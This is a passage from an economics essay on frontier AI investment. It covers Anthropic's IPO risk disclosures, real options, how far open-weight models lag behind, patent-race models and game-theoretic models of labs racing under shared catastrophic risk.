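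Investors who had been warned about these risks still paid $83 a share when Anthropic listed, above the preliminary range of $70 to $78 that Business Today reports. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the shares fell below $83 in early trading on the day of the Axios report, but it doesn't claim that the report caused the fall.

### Liability and regulation

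Anthropic's prospectus includes 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warns that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, and that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. A company that can't insure against a loss has to bear it or avoid the activity that might cause it.

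The largest possible losses may still do little to deter shareholders, who can't lose more than they invested. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but shareholders' expected loss is at most 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. Victims or the public would bear the rest. Liability should therefore deter investors more from harm the company could afford to pay for, such as damage from a faulty agent or a cyberattack.

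Regulation can hurt a lab that has done nothing wrong. Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any company's AI could lead to a public backlash and sweeping new rules, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic can't remove that risk by spending more on its own safety. A data-centre investor who expects a law soon has a reason to wait for it, because the law might change what the site can earn after the money is spent. But if the date is unknown, the investor could give up years of income waiting for a law that never passes.

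Government decisions about a single company are just as hard to predict. In February, President Trump said that federal agencies had been told to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. If uncertainty about the dispute makes customers wait, investors will also be less certain about demand.

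### Spending a little to find out

A good argument for investing early is that a company can often learn more by spending than by waiting. In staged investment, the company pays for a small first step and decides on the next one after seeing the result. Drug companies do this with clinical trials, which the teaching page *Real Options Valuation* treats as a series of options, each giving the right to buy the next.

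Suppose the lab in the worked example can spend 10 on a trial that reveals within a year which case holds. The best plan depends on whether the lab would have learned this anyway.

| Plan | Value if news arrives anyway | Value if only a trial reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Spend 100 now | 20 | 20 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 63 | 18 |
| Spend 10 on a trial now, then decide | 53 | 53 |

If the information will come out anyway, the trial wastes 10. If only a trial can reveal it, a lab that waits a year learns nothing and only delays its profit, so even spending the full 100 at once is better than waiting. Uncertainty about what more compute can do is mostly the kind that only a trial can resolve, which helps explain why labs spend so much on experiments before a final training run.

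But small trials don't always predict results at a much larger scale. If an ability appeared only in a run as large as the final one, the trial would cost as much as the project. Data centres are also hard to build in small steps, since each large site costs tens of billions of dollars.

Some of the financing described earlier is staged in a weaker sense. The lenders for Anthropic's chips are paying out their loan in stages, and Epoch AI expects the total to reach around $24 billion by summer 2027. But the lenders have already committed the full amount, so they can't stop just because the outlook for AI has worsened.

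Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceX more easily than most of its other large supply contracts. At full delivery the capacity costs about $3.1 billion a month, so leaving would cost roughly $9 billion once the 90-day notice period applies. Most of its other large suppliers let it leave only if they fail to deliver or otherwise break the contract, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Investments that open up later ones

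Uncertainty can also be a reason to invest sooner, when a first project gives a company the right or the ability to make a second. Suppose a lab would lose $50 million on its first data centre, but the experience would allow it to spend $200 million on a larger project next year. By then it will know whether the larger project is worth $300 million or $100 million, and the two are equally likely. It will go ahead only if the answer is $300 million:

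value of the later opportunity = 0.5 × (300 − 200) ÷ 1.1 ≈ $45 million

That doesn't quite cover the loss of $50 million. Suppose instead that the larger project will be worth either $400 million or nothing. Its average value is still $200 million, but the opportunity is now worth about $91 million, because the lab can take the larger gain and avoid the larger loss. This is more than the $50 million loss, so the added uncertainty alone has made the first data centre a good investment.

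Shareholders in general AI face limited losses but have unlimited potential gains. Early spending also gives labs abilities that they couldn't buy quickly later. Anthropic told investors that it needed years of heavy investment to build the software that divides its work among several makes of chip, according to Forlini. That software lets it use whichever chips turn out to be cheap or available.

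The same uncertainty can therefore be a reason to make a small early investment and a reason not to make a large irreversible one. It is a reason for the early investment only if making it gives the lab an advantage when the larger opportunity arrives. If a competitor could skip the first $50 million and still build the larger project on the same terms, the lab would have spent that money for nothing.

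## Can whoever pays for the training keep the gains?

Competitors can often avoid part of the first developer's costs, because much of what a lab pays for in training is knowledge, which is much cheaper to copy than to discover. Economists use the word appropriability for the share of an innovation's total value that its developer can keep as profit. When that share is small, a lab may refuse to fund a model even if its benefits to the world would far exceed its cost.

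### Why firms underinvest in knowledge

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) expected private firms to spend too little on research because research is risky, a firm can only partly own the results, and a discovery costs the same to make no matter how many people use it.

The difficulty of owning a discovery matters most here. Without legal protection, a firm can't sell a discovery for long, since any buyer can copy it at little or no cost. Buyers also can't judge what the discovery is worth until they know it, and by then they no longer need to pay. A firm that only sells products made with the discovery still reveals some of it, and employees who change jobs take some of it with them. Arrow thought patents could solve only part of this problem, because the law can't clearly separate similar ideas.

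Arrow also found a bias against major inventions. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, customers buy 10 units at that price, and every dollar off the price sells another 10 units. An inventor who cuts the cost to $9 can charge manufacturers $1 a unit and keep the whole gain. If the invention cuts the cost to $1, the inventor earns the most by charging $5 a unit, which lowers the price to $6 and raises sales to 50 units. The inventor collects $250 and customers gain $120, so the inventor keeps about two-thirds of the benefit. General AI would make a lot of work much cheaper, so its developer would probably have to leave a large part of the gain to customers even if nobody could copy it.

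### How much have innovators kept in the past?

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), Nordhaus used a model in which innovators' extra profits depend on how fast innovation raises productivity, what share of the gain innovators capture in the first year, and how quickly that share erodes as patents expire and competitors imitate. The first-year share came out at 7% and the erosion at 20% a year. For a gain that lasts forever, a simplified version of the calculation is:

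share kept over time ≈ first-year share × discount rate ÷ (discount rate + erosion rate)

At a discount rate of 9%, this gives 7% × 0.09 ÷ 0.29, or about 2.2%.

The 2.2% estimate is an average over very different industries. Drug companies, with strong patents, can keep much more than weather forecasters, whose knowledge is public. The estimate also counts only profits above the normal return on investment, so it doesn't mean that innovators failed to recover their costs. A small share can still be a lot of money. If general AI created $10 trillion of value a year, 2.2% of it would be $220 billion on top of a normal return.

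The prospect of keeping only a small share of the gains deters investors only if they notice it. Nordhaus calculated that if innovators could keep 90% of the gains from computers and the internet, the companies involved should have risen in value by about $6 trillion in the late 1990s, which is close to what happened. At the share innovators have historically kept, the rise should have been about $400 billion.

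### How a lab loses its advantage

Competitors can learn a lab's methods when it publishes them, but they also learn what is possible from its successful products. OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, only four months later and let anyone download it.

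Labs can discourage staff from leaving by paying them very well, but then part of the gain goes to employees instead of investors. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI awarded $6 billion of stock in 2025, equal to $1.5 million for each of the 4,000 people it employed at the end of the year.

Competitors can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, many observers credit distillation for much of Chinese labs' recent progress, although several of those labs deny it. Labs have limited legal protection. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* explains that lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so labs instead accuse competitors of breaking their terms of service. American labs now hide more of their models' written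 reasoning, which is reportedly an obstacle for DeepSeek.

Finally, competition forces prices down. The price of output comparable to GPT-4's fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (small units of text) in three years, according to a Mozilla report described in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, attributes much of the drop to them. Prices for the most advanced models are falling more slowly. In the November price lists published in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), the newest flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI cost 20% less than the versions they replaced, but still four times as much as the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Labs' costs are falling too, so a price cut doesn't reduce profit by the full amount.

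### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured an open-weight model's lag as the time between the first day a public closed model had matched its score and the day the open-weight model became available. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind that day.

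These figures show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Raschka's method excludes unreleased models, so the lag behind a lab's best internal model is probably longer.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private benchmarks may better indicate how well a copy handles a customer's unfamiliar problems.

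The gap may soon widen. Tighter American rules have made it harder for Chinese labs to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases as a result. Tom's Hardware suggests that the loss of chips and the defences against distillation could together push the gap to nine months.

### The falling cost of doing it second

Copying a model keeps getting cheaper while its first developer is trying to profit from it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a RAND economic model of this process. Once a lab has demonstrated a capability, better chips, more efficient algorithms and spreading knowledge reduce the cost of reproducing it. As that cost falls, the capability becomes worth acquiring for more companies and governments.

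The four-month run on a gigawatt site cost $2.8 billion. If chips improve by 49% a year, the same run would cost $1.9 billion a year later. If better methods also halve the computation it needs each year (an invented rate), it would cost about $940 million after one year and about $106 million after three. A company that expected to earn $1 billion from the capability would not pay for the run at first, but would within a year. It could also skip many of the experiments that make up most of a lab's research spending.

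Sytsma writes about keeping dangerous capabilities away from untrustworthy actors, but the same fall in costs also limits how long the first developer can charge a high price. Export controls and similar rules raise the cost of copying, so they can protect the leading labs' profits as well as security, though in the RAND model they only delay copying.

### Does a single model earn back its cost?

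The profit on one model depends heavily on how long it stays competitive:

lifetime profit = (monthly revenue − monthly serving cost) × months on sale − development cost

Altman and Amodei have argued that each model repays its own development, and that their companies lose money only because they are already paying for the next one. Epoch AI checked this for GPT-5 and the models OpenAI sold alongside it. From August to December 2025, these models brought in about $2 billion more than they cost to serve, but OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. At the same monthly profit, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months to break even. It was on sale for four, partly because Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model rather than an open copy, had arguably overtaken it within three months.

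Anthropic's disclosed figures for 2026 allow a similar calculation. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. OpenAI's total research and development spending that year, including staff and data, was about 1.8 times its spending on research compute. The same ratio would put Anthropic's total at $7.4 billion.

| | GPT-5 and the models sold with it | Anthropic's models |
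|---|---|---|
| Period of sales | August to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
| Revenue | $6 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Cost of serving users | $4 billion | at most $3.0 billion |
| Revenue minus serving cost | $2 billion | at least $13.3 billion |
| Earlier research and development | $5 billion (four months) | about $7.4 billion (all of 2025) |
| Result | $3 billion short | about $6 billion over |

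Both columns leave out marketing and administration, and it is unclear how much research spending to assign to any one model, since work on GPT-5 will also help its successors. Anthropic's column looks especially good because its revenue had grown 14-fold in a year, so the table compares large recent sales with a much smaller, earlier research bill. Still, Amodei's claim seems to hold for Anthropic in 2026, even though Altman's did not for GPT-5.

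At an average profit of $2.2 billion a month, Anthropic needed a little over three months to recover the $7.4 billion. The best open-weight models take about that long to catch up. If Anthropic's next development bill were four times as large and its monthly profit only doubled, recovery would take almost seven months. Anthropic would then depend on customers who stayed after a cheaper model had matched its own.

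### Why customers stay

Many customers do stay with closed providers, which took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. Closed providers may have lost some of that revenue since. @IT cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. Open-weight models made up eight of the ten most-used models there in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

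Businesses have noticed the cost. In a Bain survey reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 40% of companies said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%, and one technology executive called the risk of customers switching to cheaper models "existential". Anthropic's revenue still rose by about 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Whether this lasts depends on how capable customers need models to be. According to @IT, the research firm RedMonk argues that a model only has to be good enough for the job, and that open-weight models reached that level between April and July 2026. Interconnects in effect replies that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Both can be right, since many customers already send routine work to a cheap model and difficult problems to a powerful one.

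Scarce computing power also protects the leaders. Anyone can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, but Mozilla's recommended set-up for running it needs at least 64 AI chips. A new competitor must find those chips in a market where the largest labs have already reserved much of the supply. But this barrier protects whoever controls the chips, who may not be the company that paid for the training. A cloud provider could offer an open-weight model on its own hardware and, as Palladium points out, charge only for running it, because somebody else paid to develop it.

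### Could a lead grow instead?

A lab's advantage would be worth far more if it helped the lab pull further ahead. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models two competing economies and finds three ways this could happen: AI speeds up AI research, wider use produces data that improve the models, or income from AI pays for more hardware. Imitation and the slow pace of building work in the other direction. In a much simpler form:

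next year's lead ≈ this year's lead × (1 + feedback − imitation)

If imitation closes 50% of the lead each year and feedback adds 20%, the lead shrinks by 30% a year. If feedback adds 80%, the lead grows by 30% a year, and even a small head start eventually becomes very large. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and found both outcomes were possible. The simulations provide little evidence about which is more likely, and they assume that general AI can fully replace human labour and works reliably.

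There are early signs of the second kind of feedback. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed labs will gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from their users, which developers can't easily collect when their models run on other people's computers.

A lab could also keep its best model private and use it for research, so that competitors couldn't train on its answers. Arrow thought that owners who kept a discovery to themselves might be unable to exploit it as well as others could. General AI could remove much of that disadvantage, since the system could exploit the discovery itself. A private model brings in no sales, but investors who believe that a lead will grow may accept that, or poor profits on each model, to help the lab be first.

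### Does copying bring general AI sooner or later?

Copying lowers the reward for leading, just as a tax on the gains would, but copying also lets more people try. Arrow pointed out that, apart from the inventor's talent, the main input into new knowledge is existing knowledge, so secrecy makes everyone's research less efficient. When DeepSeek publishes a cheaper way to train models, for example, the largest labs can use it too.

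Suppose a leading lab has a 10% chance of reaching general AI in a given year, and ten smaller labs have a 1% chance each. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 19%. If easier copying halves the leader's chance but raises the number of smaller labs to 30, the combined chance rises to about 30%. But if general AI requires a training run that only the leader can afford, the smaller labs have no chance, and easier copying cuts the combined chance from 10% to 5%. Whether easier copying brings general AI sooner therefore depends on whether the missing step is an idea that many teams could find or an experiment that few could pay for.

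The smaller labs also have trouble keeping their gains. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, says open-weight models are expensive to develop and their developers often have no clear way to earn the money back. Meta has moved from open to closed models, Moonshot has tightened its licence terms, and developers now wait longer before releasing weights, increasingly for commercial reasons, according to @IT. China supports its open-weight labs partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. Without that kind of support, fewer companies would give their models away, and the leaders would keep more of what they earn.

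Copying hasn't yet stopped the leading labs from increasing their spending, so its main effect has probably been to put more competitors close to the frontier and bring general AI slightly nearer. That could change as training gets more expensive. If a lab needs seven months of sales to recover its costs but expects a cheap copy after four, it has a good reason to let another lab develop the next model first.

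## Does competition make firms spend sooner and more?

A lab whose work might be copied has a reason to let others go first, but it also has a reason to spend early and heavily, because it could lose the market to a competitor. Economists study this second incentive with models of patent races, in which several firms try to make the same discovery and the first to succeed wins the prize. A firm that spends more is more likely to finish first, though it can still lose to a luckier rival that spent less.

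### How a patent race works

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays for its research once, at the start. In a simplified form, each firm's expected profit is:

expected profit = V × h ÷ (a + h + r) − x

- V is the value of the prize to the winner.
- x is what the firm spends.
- h is the firm's chance of success per year, which rises with x, although each extra dollar eventually adds less.
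- a is the combined chance per year that one of its rivals succeeds.
- r is the discount rate.

If four firms each have a 10% chance of success per year and the discount rate is 10%, each firm's expected winnings are 0.1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 20% of the prize. That is less than an equal share of 25% because the prize is probably a few years away and is discounted for the delay.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed how firms pay. In their version a firm spends x every year until somebody wins, on top of a fixed entry cost F:

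expected profit = (V × h − x) ÷ (a + h + r) − F

This change reverses one of Loury's main results. In Loury's model, each firm spends less as rivals join, because it can't get the money back and is less likely to win. In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm spends more. A firm that succeeds this year wins the prize but gives up its chance of winning it later. Without rivals, that later chance is worth a lot, so the firm can take its time. Rivals make it worth less, so the firm gains more by succeeding now.

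The table applies both formulas to an invented race for a $100 billion prize, with a discount rate of 10% and no entry cost. Quadrupling a firm's spending doubles its yearly chance of success, and a firm with no rivals would spend just enough to expect success in ten years.

| Number of firms | Cost paid up front: spending per firm | Average time to first success | Cost paid yearly: spending per firm per year | Average time to first success |
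|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.5 billion | 10 years | $3.3 billion | 10 years |
| 2 | $11.0 billion | 5.3 years | $4.6 billion | 4.2 years |
| 4 | $7.7 billion | 3.2 years | $5.8 billion | 1.9 years |

In both versions, the first success comes sooner with more firms. When the cost is up front, each firm spends less but there are more firms, so total spending by all firms rises from $12.5 billion to about $31 billion. When the cost runs until someone wins, each firm spends faster but for fewer years, and its expected total spending falls from about $33 billion to about $11 billion.

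Chips that a lab buys outright fit Loury's model better, although the lab can resell or repurpose them if it loses. Compute that a lab rents by the month fits Lee and Wilde's model better. But a long lease with minimum payments works much like a purchase. The roughly $682 billion that Anthropic can't easily escape is therefore closer to an up-front cost, even though the payments are spread over many years. Its SpaceX contracts become a running cost once it can leave at 90 days' notice. If the two models are right, a new competitor should make a lab more cautious about signing long contracts and more willing to spend on compute that it can cancel.

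### Can a lab that is behind catch up?

In both models no firm gets ahead, because past spending has no effect on today's chance of success. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, let experience improve a firm's chances. If the race would be profitable for one firm but not for two, and the follower can never overtake, the follower should drop out immediately, however small the leader's head start. Both firms know that the leader will be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against a rival, so the follower can't outlast it.

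The follower has a reason to continue if it might overtake the leader. This can happen when research has several stages and the follower might complete one first, or when firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay. Firms then compete hard while they are nearly level, and the follower drops out if the leader gets far enough ahead.

Frontier AI looks more like the close race. Google arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months of its release, and labs internally use strong models that competitors can't see. A lab that is slightly behind therefore has good reason to keep spending.

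It is less clear how being ahead affects a firm's spending. *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?* reviews models in which the leader spends more than its followers and so tends to stay ahead. But it also describes simulations in which the leader relies on its existing knowledge and cuts its spending, while the follower spends more to catch up.

An established company may also have more to lose than a newcomer has to gain. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 billion, but would earn only $30 billion if a rival entered successfully, and the rival would earn the same. The monopolist would pay up to $70 billion to keep the rival out, while the rival would pay at most $30 billion to enter. Gilbert explains that this result depends on strong assumptions, including that the highest spender is almost certain to win. If success is uncertain and the invention would make the old product obsolete,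 the monopolist has less reason to spend than the newcomer, because the new profits would replace profits it already earns.

Google's search business shows both incentives. According to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* (2026), growth in search revenue slowed, partly because Google's AI Mode earns less, even as growth in queries reached a five-year high. If nobody else could offer AI, Google would have a reason to hold it back to protect its search profits. Since others can, Google may lose those profits whether or not it invests.

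### When a rival makes waiting costly

Competition can also change when a firm invests. In the earlier example, a project costs $100 million and returns $300 million next year with probability 0.4, or $20 million with probability 0.6. At a discount rate of 10%, investing now is worth $20 million, but waiting a year for news is worth $63 million. Now suppose that a rival will use the delay to take half of the good payoff. In millions of dollars:

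value of waiting = 0.4 × (150 ÷ 1.1 − 100) ÷ 1.1 ≈ 13

Investing now is worth more, so the firm goes ahead without the news. Economists call this pre-emption.

The threat has to be serious to have this effect. Waiting is still better unless the firm would lose more than about 43% of the good payoff. If it would lose half, waiting is still better unless the firm is more than 86% sure that the rival will act.

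Investing early also has to keep the rival out. If the rival invests now whatever the firm does, and the two split the good payoff, then:

value of investing now = (0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 20) ÷ 1.1 − 100 ≈ −35

Waiting is still worth 13, so the firm should let the rival take the risk. A determined competitor is a reason to hurry only if the first firm to finish gets something the second doesn't.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies this reasoning to general AI and assumes that the second firm or country to develop it gets almost nothing, so waiting has little value. Tan also cites Weeds (2002), in which great uncertainty can lead both rivals to delay investing.

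Tan's most surprising result is that the risk of catastrophe doesn't slow this race, however bad the catastrophe would be. If a rival's unsafe system would ruin everyone, a firm can't protect itself by letting the rival go first. The firm faces the same possible loss whether it leads or follows, so that loss doesn't affect its choice between the two.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different conclusion. It models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. The risk of disaster rises as the more advanced firm moves ahead of what safety research can handle. The firms race when the risk is low, may race or hold back when it is intermediate, and hold back when it is high enough. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a while.

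Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh mainly about whether a firm that slows down can expect its rival to do the same. Tan assumes that slowing down wouldn't change the rival's progress, so the firm gains nothing by it. Fudenberg and Koh let the rival respond, but their firms pay nothing for development, so their model can address the pace of research but not how much investors would spend on it.

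### Gan's estimate of the effect on speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster competing labs would go than labs under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Three labs each choose a fixed share of their compute for research on more capable models. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. Each lab's compute doubles every six months, whatever share it chooses. More compute and help from AI both speed up research, but quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so slower labs know more about safety by the time they reach each level of capability.

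A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Each lab chooses its research share to get the highest payoff:

payoff = chance of no catastrophe × discount for delay × (base value + prize × chance of winning the prize)

A lab gains from reaching general AI early because it gets its payoff sooner and is more likely to win the prize. Its speed also adds to the risk of catastrophe, but the lab bears only a third of that added expected harm. Gan calls the other two-thirds the hazard externality.

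To see what this does to speed, Gan asks how much safer an extra month of delay must make the takeoff before a lab accepts it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period:

required cut in hazard for a racing lab = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the labs would accept the delay for a cut of only 0.25%, because one of them wins the same prize whenever they finish. Racing labs would need a cut 33 times as large.

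| Case | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for finishing first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Reward remains, but each lab bears the full risk of its own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

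The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize first lowers it by 63 points, or 91% of that reduction. But if each lab first has to bear the full risk of its own research, removing the contest accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The order matters because a lab that bears only a third of the risk gives three times as much weight to every gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

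If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when it is removed before the hazard externality and 20% when it is removed after, or 44% on average. By that average, the hazard externality matters slightly more than the contest.

#### What the 18 months can and can't tell us

The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, along with the 75% chance of catastrophe and the number of labs. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, and chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the incentive from the prize would have to be for labs to race that hard despite so much danger, but it can't show that the prize is why they race.

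When the takeoff at full speed would last less than about 13 months, no contest of any strength makes the labs choose a 50% research share. A shorter takeoff packs the same danger into less time, so the extra exposure from going slower cancels more of the benefit of having longer to learn about safety. At a 50% share, it cancels more than half of that benefit in a 9-month takeoff and about a quarter in an 18-month one. If Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, labs in a 9-month or 12-month takeoff race as fast as the model allows, with 95% of their compute in research. The contest still rewards speed in these cases, even though the model can't reproduce the assumed 50%.

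The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. At 10%, an extra month of delay would cut the hazard by only 0.63%, less than the 0.75% that labs would require even without a prize. They would therefore put more than half their compute into research just to get their payoff sooner. Surveys that Gan cites put AI researchers' median estimate of catastrophe at 5% to 10%. Gan argues that the chance during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, but anyone who puts it at 10% can explain fast research without a contest.

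The fit also fails if the risk remaining after a 12-month pause is above about 49% (Gan assumes 40%), or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from using a powerful model rather than from training a stronger one.

Gan models how labs divide their compute, not how they raise the money for it, which is its biggest limitation for a question about investment. Compute that doubles every six months grows 8-fold in 18 months but almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. Somebody would have to pay for that growth while labs used 0.06% of the compute to develop better models. Customers might pay, but Gan leaves their payments out of the labs' payoff. The 51-month gap between racing and the common rule is therefore a poor guide to how far competition for investment has moved the date of general AI.

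The model is more useful for showing which changes make labs race harder. With two labs, the research share falls to 11% and the takeoff lasts about 28 months. With four, labs reach the 95% limit and finish in under 15 months. These results assume that each new lab brings its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed amount of resources among the firms, and still finds that adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number, firms race even though they expect reaching general AI to leave them worse off.

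A lab achieves little by slowing down alone. If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction in risk is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it applied to all three.

### Do firms spend because their rivals do?

Several executives have said that spending too little is the greater risk. In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the risk of underinvesting "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting, according to Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*. His stated reason was that Alphabet could use the infrastructure for other purposes if it built too much. That argument would hold even without competitors, because it is about recovering the cost of a mistake.

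Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described something closer to a race in September 2025. He said that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that it would be worse to plan for superintelligence in five years if it became possible in three. If there is a 20% chance that the technology arrives early, and Meta would waste $200 billion by building early if the technology didn't arrive early, then building early makes sense only if being late would cost Meta more than $800 billion.

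Executives who want shareholders to accept large budgets have a reason to emphasise the danger of falling behind, but some outside observers also see a race. *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, by Sequoia Capital, an investor in technology companies, describes the large cloud companies as an oligopoly whose members can't wait to see how AI develops because they are defending a $250 billion market. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does best by investing heavily whatever the others do, even though the result may be too much investment overall. In this account, firms risk losing money by overinvesting because falling behind would threaten their existence.

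Anthropic's experience counts against the claim that falling behind on compute is fatal. Its early caution about buying compute didn't last, but that period evidently didn't ruin the company, since its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was well above OpenAI's.

Share price movements are some evidence that investors expect the large companies to match each other's spending. In July 2026, Alphabet raised the top of its 2026 capex forecast from $190 billion to $205 billion. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell about 7% the next day, despite the largest quarterly profit in its history. Shares in the other hyperscalers also fell, which Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) links to worries about how much those companies would have to spend to keep pace. If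 investors had seen Alphabet's plan purely as a sign of strong demand for AI, its competitors' shares should have risen.

Analysts' capex forecasts for all five hyperscalers have also risen together. Mint reports that estimates for the 2027 financial year have increased by an average of 183%, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion.

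This pattern could arise because companies copied each other or because they all saw the same surge in customers. The evidence for the surge is good. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew 103% from a year earlier at Google Cloud, 48% at Microsoft's Azure and 62% in Oracle's cloud business, according to Asianet Newsable. Andy Jassy said in April that Amazon's roughly $200 billion of spending was not "on a hunch", because customers had already made commitments.

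Customers' contracts don't account for all of the spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $561 billion of cloud orders still to deliver, according to *AI Is Not Overvalued. It Is Underestimated* (Heffernan, 2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Alphabet also buys equipment for its own products and the commitments may run for longer. But a good part of its spending evidently depends on a judgment about future demand, and fear of competitors can influence that judgment. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, said in September that some AI spending could simply be "table stakes", meaning what a firm must spend to keep competing (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

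The companies don't always match each other's spending increases. After the third quarter, Alphabet kept its 2026 capex plan unchanged and Microsoft lowered its forecast slightly, even though Amazon's budget had risen to $220 billion. Shareholders are also pushing for restraint. Meta's shares fell 6.1% in October after it raised its future spending commitments by $125 billion to $825 billion. In The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech’s strong earnings* (2026), portfolio manager John Belton says investors have "absolutely no patience right now for higher capex". Shareholders' objections might eventually slow the race, but so far they have mostly lowered share prices without reducing budgets.

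Lab leaders have also called for restraint. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed slowing the development of AI capabilities to give safety research time to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Later that month Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. But Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI. Two months after Amodei's proposal, Anthropic raised about $117.6 billion by issuing new shares. A lab can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still buy more compute because it doubts that the others will slow down.

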